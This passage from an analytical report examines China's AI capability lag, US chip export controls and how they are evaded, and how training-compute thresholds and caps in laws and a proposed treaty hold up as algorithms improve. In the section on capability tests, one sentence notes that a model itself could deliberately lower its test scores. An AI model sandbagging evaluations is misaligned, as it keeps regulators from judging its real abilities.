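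They argue more convincingly that intense competition and open publication let each Chinese laboratory build on the others' experiments, which saves discovery compute. K3, for example, uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and improves on its method for balancing work among experts. Such sharing could make China's combined research more productive than one would expect from its total compute, even though American developers can read the same papers.

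The greatest uncertainty is the size of the compute gap between individual models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining, 10 to 100 times less than Forethought's estimate of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for frontier models. If the gap is tenfold, general progress of 10x a year explains nearly all of an eight-month lag. If it is a hundredfold, DeepSeek would need a further advantage of about 11x, which is more than distillation is likely to provide. That would be strong evidence against Epoch AI's view, but leading American companies don't publish the figures needed to settle the question.

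No Chinese developer has yet taken a lasting lead on a broad measure. Moonshot's K3 reached first place in Arena's ranking of coding models within hours of its launch, so a compute-constrained developer can lead in a commercially important specialty. However, Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because it did not have enough compute to meet demand.

Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, given export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It is less certain about the longer term. The leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stays the same.

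## Do chip export controls still work if algorithms improve?

American export controls probably still slow Chinese AI developers, but faster algorithmic progress means that a given chip shortage delays them less. The controls restrict large training runs more than small experiments. Chinese companies have also obtained so many restricted chips that their results are a poor test of what the controls could achieve.

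### The controls since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, says it targets chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with modified chips such as the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3. In October 2023, BIS changed the performance limits to cover the H800 and began requiring licenses for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In December 2024, it extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

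Policy then loosened. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

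In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider case by case whether to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limit for this review at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales, and they must not delay American orders.

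Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centers this way. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that over ten Chinese companies had American approval, but that Chinese regulators blocked large imports to encourage use of domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even licensed chips to China.

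The other legal route seemed to be renting time on chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule didn't mention this, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet Chinese demand. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license when a data center gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, with an exception for the recommendation systems of shops and social media.

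| Route to American chips | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying H20s or H200s | License possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buying Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin chips | Barred |
| Renting chips in other countries | License needed above 12 million TPP |
| Shipping chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | License needed, except for American companies |

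These positions may not last. President Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he also suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once better chips exist.

Enforcement is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, which could leave the new remote-access rule open to challenge. An American indictment described in wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* alleges that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China.

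### Experiments, training runs and users

Export controls can restrict the compute used to discover methods, train models with them and serve users. The rental threshold is useful for comparing the first two. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. The table assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

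| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment the size of GPT-2's training | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 hours |
| The experiments behind multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Pretraining DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| A training run at the low end of Forethought's frontier range | 10²⁶ | 11 years |

The compute used to discover algorithmic improvements is therefore the hardest to restrict. About half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more operations than the experiment in the first row. The threshold also applies to each data center separately unless the centers are linked, so a company could apparently stay below it by renting smaller amounts of compute in several places. Researchers can split experiments among sites much more easily than they can split one large training run.

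Because some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, chip export controls are somewhat more effective at slowing discovery by Chinese laboratories. These laboratories may miss some of the improvements or find them later, though they lose less if someone else publishes the method.

Export controls restrict execution compute more, and scale dependence matters most there. A developer whose training runs stop growing misses the extra savings that existing methods provide at larger scale. At Forethought's estimated rates, five years of progress would make training about 380x more efficient for a developer whose runs grow with the field, but only 25x for one limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP. These rates come mostly from the switch to Transformers, which Chinese developers have already made, so the future difference may be smaller.

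Mixture of experts is a more current example. If both sides use it and its advantage grows at the rate Tian and colleagues found, a tenfold compute gap has the same effect as a 13-fold gap would if both sides trained dense models. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers made a tenfold gap equivalent to a 24-fold one. Known scale-dependent gains therefore strengthen the case for controls, but recent ones do so only slightly.

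Serving a model takes compute for as long as people use it, even if the training method improves. The most useful savings in serving compute, such as those from compressed attention, depend mainly on the number and length of conversations, so scale-dependent training gains should make little difference to them. Export controls can still limit a company's revenue, as when Moonshot paused new subscriptions for lack of compute.

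But serving is also where Chinese chips compete best. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, which relies on DeepSeek's own figures, reports that DeepSeek's software improvements made the Ascend 950DT generate text 2.75 times as fast. Each chip now generates about 30% as much text as Nvidia's GB200 at the same response time, with only 17% of the GB200's peak computing speed. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the Huawei chip reads at half the GB200's speed. Pretraining depends more on computing speed, so this improvement doesn't carry over to it.

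### What a shortage costs in months

The table shows how much a loss of chips lengthens the lag, under the simple model from the previous section, if the compute needed to match an older model falls 3x or 10x a year. As before, the model assumes that American training compute grows 2.8x a year.

| Change | Added lag at 3x a year | Added lag at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| The compute gap grows from threefold to eightfold | 5.5 months | 3.5 months |
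| Chinese developers lose 40% of their compute | 2.9 months | 1.8 months |
| One developer loses 70% of its pretraining compute | 6.8 months | 4.3 months |
| Chinese compute stops growing for a year | 5.8 months | 3.7 months |

The first row matches Azhar and Petrovic's estimates for 2023 and early 2026. It is an upper limit on what the controls achieved in that period, because American companies also widened the gap by investing more.

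The 40% comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the institute expects overseas rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. Perfect enforcement against both would thus add only two or three months on average.

Some companies would lose much more. According to industry research cited in Huxiu's investment analysis *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), Moonshot does about 70% of its pretraining on Blackwell chips rented abroad.

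Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay by about a third in every row. The actual delays could be longer if new methods work less well in smaller training runs.

### Stopping progress or keeping a lead

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether models could keep improving under hardware restrictions. They concluded that models could, because compute-independent innovations such as rotary embeddings help at any scale. Barnett reached a similar conclusion about discovery compute.

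Both arguments make a convincing case that controls can't keep China below a fixed level of capability forever. They make a much weaker case that controls can't preserve a lead, because American developers can use the same innovations. The compute-independent gains may also be modest, since Gundlach and colleagues measured only small savings from refinements to the Transformer.

Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay that efficiency gains make chips more important. He wrote that companies spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, because a more capable model is worth so much. He expected the most powerful systems of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought well-enforced controls would determine whether China could get them.

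Spending has risen as he predicted, and the largest American companies now use millions of chips. But DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed only 2,000 to 2,500, and it was at most about eight months behind on most tests. Controls that deny China millions of chips may stop it from taking the lead, but to keep it from following closely, they would have to stop shipments of a few thousand, which is much harder to enforce.

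### Does DeepSeek V4 show that the controls work?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks chip export controls still work. In Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, he notes that DeepSeek's own estimate of V4's lag roughly agrees with other estimates of a seven-month American lead. He adds that the lead may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their research.

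V4's lag is consistent with effective controls, but a developer with less money would also lag without any controls. DeepSeek's difficulties are more direct evidence. ChinaTalk cites a Chinese report that the company postponed work on generating images and other media mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. According to ChinaTalk, political pressure to prove the worth of Chinese chips probably led to the failed training run that delayed V4. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had less reason to try switching to Chinese chips.

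Chips that get past the controls weaken the arguments on both sides. V4's weights carry traces of Blackwell chips, which China could not legally import. If DeepSeek trained V4 on them, we can't infer from the model's near-success that algorithms can replace chips, or from its lag what strict controls would do. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Blackwell chips also turned up in a data center used by China Telecom. A fair test of the controls would need a period when China obtained few such chips.

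### Why the effects arrive late

Chips keep working after a rule bans further sales. DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on H800s, fourteen months after BIS restricted that chip. But a stockpile becomes less of an advantage as other developers buy more chips. If Chinese compute stopped growing today, an eightfold gap would become about 22-fold in a year and 63-fold in two.

The November 2026 rule gives existing data centers 90 days to get a license, until 17 February 2027. A developer could finish a pretraining run before then and release the model months later, so models released before mid-2027 will provide little evidence of the rule's effect on pretraining. Even if the rule stopped all growth in Chinese compute, the lag would grow by only four to six months in the first year, which is about how much published estimates of the current lag already differ.

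The H200s in Hong Kong could delay the effect further. Together, 600,000 of them could in theory perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, which is within Forethought's range for a frontier training run. No company is likely to get them all, but Chinese regulators could ease the shortage considerably by letting the chips in, if the American licenses remain valid.

New data centers also take years. According to Huxiu, Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek planned one in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, and that delivery would take at least 18 months. The chips would cost about $2.6 billion. Huxiu doesn't expect full results until 2028.

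### Does scarcity help in the long run?

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese laboratories are learning to use chips more efficiently because chips are scarce, and that this skill will remain useful when they have more. Huxiu makes a version of this argument, pointing to DeepSeek's reductions in the compute needed per token. It expects the controls to become less effective if domestic chips prove good enough for training.

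Whether an algorithmic gain lasts depends partly on its type. Scale-invariant methods found in small runs will work just as well in large ones. But a laboratory short of compute is more likely to overlook methods that help only at large scale, and some of the techniques it uses may stop helping as its runs grow. American companies can also copy any methods that Chinese laboratories publish.

Software for Chinese chips is different because American companies have little use for it. DeepSeek has adapted its main calculation and communication programs to Huawei's chips and published the adapted versions, which makes it easier for other Chinese developers to switch to those chips. Export controls probably sped up this work by making the supply of Nvidia's chips unreliable. But the work has delayed DeepSeek, and China still has to manufacture the chips.

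### DeepSeek's Huawei plan

DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and "must succeed", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報擬優先採用華為芯片訓練AI，計劃開發8萬億參數模型* (2026). He also said DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek would train its next major model on Huawei's chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives 2027 as the date. DeepSeek has not announced the plan.

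The 950DT performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, roughly 22% as many as Nvidia's B200. If DeepSeek used 950DTs as efficiently as it used its chips for V3, 16,000 of them could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about a month, and all 160,000 could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. A run of that size would count as frontier-sized under Forethought's current range, but probably won't by the time DeepSeek has all the chips.

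Connecting so many chips is the main difficulty. In DeepSeek's tests, spreading a model's experts over 128 chips instead of 8 cut the speed of one important communication step by 20%. Huawei claims that a group of 1,000 chips runs for an average of 300 hours between failures. At the same failure rate per chip, a group of 16,000 would fail about every 19 hours, and each failure could interrupt the whole run. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's published tests cover individual components on an experimental setup and don't show how well a full training run would work. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chips did well at running models but still struggled with training.

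The controls would look much weaker if DeepSeek pretrained V5 on Huawei chips in 2027, used at least as much compute as for V4-Pro, and came within about eight months of the best American models on private tests. A second Chinese company doing the same would be even stronger evidence, because DeepSeek's order alone would take about 40% of a year's production of Huawei's 950DT, according to Huxiu's estimate.

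Supporters of the controls would have better evidence if DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips, postponed V5 beyond 2027 or fell a year or more behind. Testers would also need to examine the model before post-training, because American companies' safeguards against distillation could also widen the lag. A strong V5 trained on undisclosed hardware would do little to show whether the controls work.

The amount of compute used to train DeepSeek's V5 will matter as much as whose chips it was trained on. If V5 nearly matches the leading models with 10²⁵ FLOP, better methods or distillation will have made up for much of the compute shortage. If it needs 10²⁶ FLOP on Huawei chips, China will have got around the controls mainly by building its own hardware.

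## Do training-compute thresholds and caps hold as algorithms improve?

Training-compute thresholds apply to the models developers train, whereas chip controls limit the chips they can buy. A fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models each year, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability. Scale-dependent gains may slow this trend, but reinforcement learning and distillation speed it up. The problem is less serious for a threshold that triggers reporting and testing than for a cap, which forbids training above a set amount of compute.

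### Laws and treaty proposals

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission, text as of July 2026), a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The developer can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

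California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law requires developers to publish a report on each new model above that level and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in March and now closely matches California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

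None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would. The treaty is meant to postpone AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely.

| Rule | Level (FLOP) | Consequence above it |
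|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, reporting and security duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties for large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California |
| Proposed treaty, monitoring | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Proposed treaty, cap | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Proposed treaty, cap on further training of existing models | 10²³ | Ban |

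Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the treaty's cap but only a third of the lowest legal threshold. Other proposed caps are higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, that thousandfold range corresponds to more than six years of progress.

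### How long a tenfold margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the treaty comes into force. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a tenfold margin. If the compute needed falls by a factor of p each year, the margin lasts ln(10) / ln(p) years. The table uses values of p from the earlier comparison of older and newer models.

| Yearly fall | Kind of progress | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
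|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | Pretraining with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.6 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3x | Pretraining while runs grow | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess for all improvements | 1.0 | 10²² |
| 16x | Finished models on benchmarks, median | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60x | Finished models on benchmarks, weighted average | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The 10x to 16x range is the most relevant for a regulator who wants to know when smaller developers will match today's leading models on common tests. It includes gains from better data, reasoning and training on stronger models' outputs. The slower rates suit a treaty that stops training runs from growing and prevents anyone from building stronger models whose outputs others could train on.

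The last column is a reason to doubt that the fastest rates can continue. At 16x a year, a developer could match a 10²⁵-FLOP model after three years with about as much compute as GPT-2 took. At 60x, it would need about a fortieth of GPT-2's compute.

Scher estimated the two fastest rates in separate work, but the treaty proposal uses the historical rate of 3x. If catch-up on benchmarks is the better indicator of danger, the proposed cap would need to come down much sooner than the proposal's text suggests.

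### When a large-scale gain leaves a threshold alone

A new method erodes a threshold only if it lets developers build a model below the threshold that previously took more compute than the threshold allows. A gain that appears only in larger runs can't do this. Take an invented method that breaks even at 10²⁵ FLOP and has a compute-equivalent gain above that level of

f(C) = (C / 10²⁵)^0.28

A model that used to take 10²⁷ FLOP now takes 2.8 × 10²⁶, and one that used to take 10²⁶ takes 5.2 × 10²⁵, while one that took 10²⁵ still does. For any old requirement C above the threshold, the new requirement, C / f(C), is also above it. The largest developers get better models for the same money, but the threshold still covers all of those models.

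Scale dependence alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the method must also be useless below the threshold. The Transformer's gain also grows with scale, but it starts in very small runs. If a government had set a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP when developers used LSTMs, the switch to Transformers would have made it ineffective. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines, a Transformer trained with less than a third of the threshold compute matches an LSTM trained with a hundred times the threshold. But such a switch happens only once, so it can't keep weakening a threshold year after year.

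### Would a cap last longer than expected?

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than people had assumed. Part of the historical 3x-a-year gain in algorithmic efficiency came from older methods saving more compute as runs grew, and a cap would stop runs from growing. Governments would then have less need to restrict research into better algorithms.

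Scher and colleagues want to restrict such research, although they call doing so "normally a bad idea". Their first reason is that steady progress would force inspectors to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. Their proposed treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. By their optimistic calculation, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. To keep up with progress of 3x a year, governments would have to lower the limit to a single H100 within two and a half years, or within a little over four years if progress were 1.9x a year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

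The 1.9x rate may be too high for a world with a cap, since nearly all of it came from the switch to Transformers. But it applies to runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's cap, and nobody knows how quickly researchers would find new methods that work at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden breakthroughs and about approaches to AI that need far less compute than deep learning. Forethought's argument does little to address either concern. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by Barnett's estimate, 1/250 of the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins. Another invention of that kind could come from runs too small to be monitored. Scale dependence therefore weakens the case for restricting research but doesn't remove it.

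### Holding back algorithms while compute grows

Forethought's second conclusion is about the opposite policy, in which governments let compute grow but try to slow algorithmic progress. The AI 2040 proposal, for example, would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² FLOP in 2035.

Scale-dependent methods would be hard to suppress during such a build-up. If a method broke even at 10²⁶ FLOP and its gain grew as slowly as Ant Group's researchers found for mixture of experts (about 1.3x per tenfold increase in compute), the gain would reach roughly 5x at 10³². If it grew as fast as the Transformer's, it would reach about 190x. Researchers would notice a gain that large even if their first version of the method worked badly. Forethought imagines a world that had never discovered the Transformer, where a poor version built today might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead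 of 1,000 times. Larger runs might also reveal methods that nobody could have found at smaller scales.

This is a good argument that researchers would discover the methods, but governments might still prevent developers from using them. Only a few organizations could afford a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, so inspectors would have few places to check. The treaty already has a suitable rule, which limits monitored runs to techniques on an approved list.

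### Reasoning and distillation below the limit

Both of Forethought's conclusions rely mainly on evidence about pretraining loss. A cap would also work better if the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning depended on scale, but that is unproven, and developers can already make models much more capable with little compute.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took roughly 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain V3. This is only slightly above the treaty's cap on further training of existing models. If inspectors approved the run, a developer could therefore stay within the cap and still gain much of the improvement that separates a reasoning model from an ordinary one.

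Distillation would be even harder to detect. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over the examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 takes about 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the monitoring threshold. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do this in about 14 hours under the treaty proposal's assumptions about speed.

A cap would eventually limit distillation too, because nobody could legally train a stronger teacher model. Small models might improve quickly for a few years and then level off near the capability of the best models from before the treaty. That limit would do little for safety if those older models were already dangerous. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

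Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it runs, which doesn't add to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as one above it. The improvement has limits, and a model at GPT-4's level may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. The paper suggests adding a second, lower threshold but notes that any rule based on how people use a model is harder to apply than one based on training.

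### How to count the compute

The existing laws close some of these gaps by counting more than pretraining. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and New York does the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. They wrote before reasoning models appeared. Some developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so counting only pretraining would miss a growing part of training.

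A teacher model's training compute is harder to assign. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a cap that adds the teacher's training compute to the student's. This would stop developers from using distillation to evade the cap, but a university project that fine-tunes a small model on a leading model's answers would also count as a very large training run.

New York's original law separated the two cases by spending. It covered distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). At $50 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's Fable, $5 million would buy 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. The final version instead follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's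 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That definition doesn't mention distillation.

DeepSeek's 2026 models show that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which compute is counted. V4-Pro's pretraining used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Adding a little over 3% for post-training, synthetic data or the attention calculations that the usual rule omits would put it above. V4.1-Flash, a newer model that roughly matched V4-Pro before post-training, used less than half as much pretraining compute, so it is below the EU threshold unless its later training used more compute than its pretraining. Both models are far below the American thresholds, even though V4-Pro is only months behind the leading models.

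### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a cheap first filter for picking out the models that regulators should examine. Regulators can estimate training compute before a run begins, and cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's secrets. A developer using a given method can't reduce training compute without making the model worse. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares startups and academics.

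Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She considers fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Distillation, fine-tuning and longer reasoning during use support her objection, because each can make a model more dangerous with little additional training compute.

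Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk. It predicts loss, which predicts ability, which predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. They reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

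The first-filter argument is strongest for abilities that nobody has seen before. These usually appear first in the largest models, and scale-dependent gains make that more likely. Regulators who examine those models can learn what to expect from smaller ones several months later. But the filter does little to control the smaller models, some of which will be open-weight models that their developers can't withdraw. Hooker's criticism is most convincing for these smaller models, and it is even stronger against a cap, because no later test corrects a cap's mistakes.

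### Moving the threshold

As algorithms improve, there are reasons both to lower and to raise a training-compute threshold. Lowering it would keep it tied to the same level of ability but would cover many small developers. Raising it would keep the number of covered models manageable but leave out increasingly capable ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only a handful above 10²⁵.

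The EU faces this choice now. The European Commission says the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. Forethought estimates that the frontier has since moved to between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would end the legal presumption that models like V4-Pro and Kimi K3 pose systemic risk. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold doesn't always need to fall when a given ability takes less compute to reach, because society may learn to cope with that ability.

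### Other ways to decide which models to cover

Capability tests track danger more closely than compute does, but developers can run them only after at least some training. Thorough tests are also expensive, and a developer or even the model itself could deliberately lower the scores. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to filter models by compute first and then use tests. The EU also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can consider the model's size, data and number of users, so it could still designate V4.1-Flash.

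Another option is to count "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it because there is no agreed way to measure it. Scale-dependent gains make the problem worse, because the gap in effective compute between two models depends on which old method serves as the baseline. A law would have to specify that method as well as the amount of effective compute.

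Better algorithms don't directly weaken a revenue test such as California's $500 million threshold. The test keeps the heaviest duties off small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. California's legislature acknowledges in the law that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future and could require further legislation.

Regular revision can correct a threshold's level if it happens quickly enough. The proposed treaty would let its director-general change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which it would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold when necessary and names algorithmic improvements as a reason. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months. They also describe a threshold that would automatically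 stay at one-tenth the compute of the largest training run.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions once a year, starting by 1 January 2027. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 10x a year, the threshold could be ten times too high by the next review. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both factors favor keeping a compute threshold.
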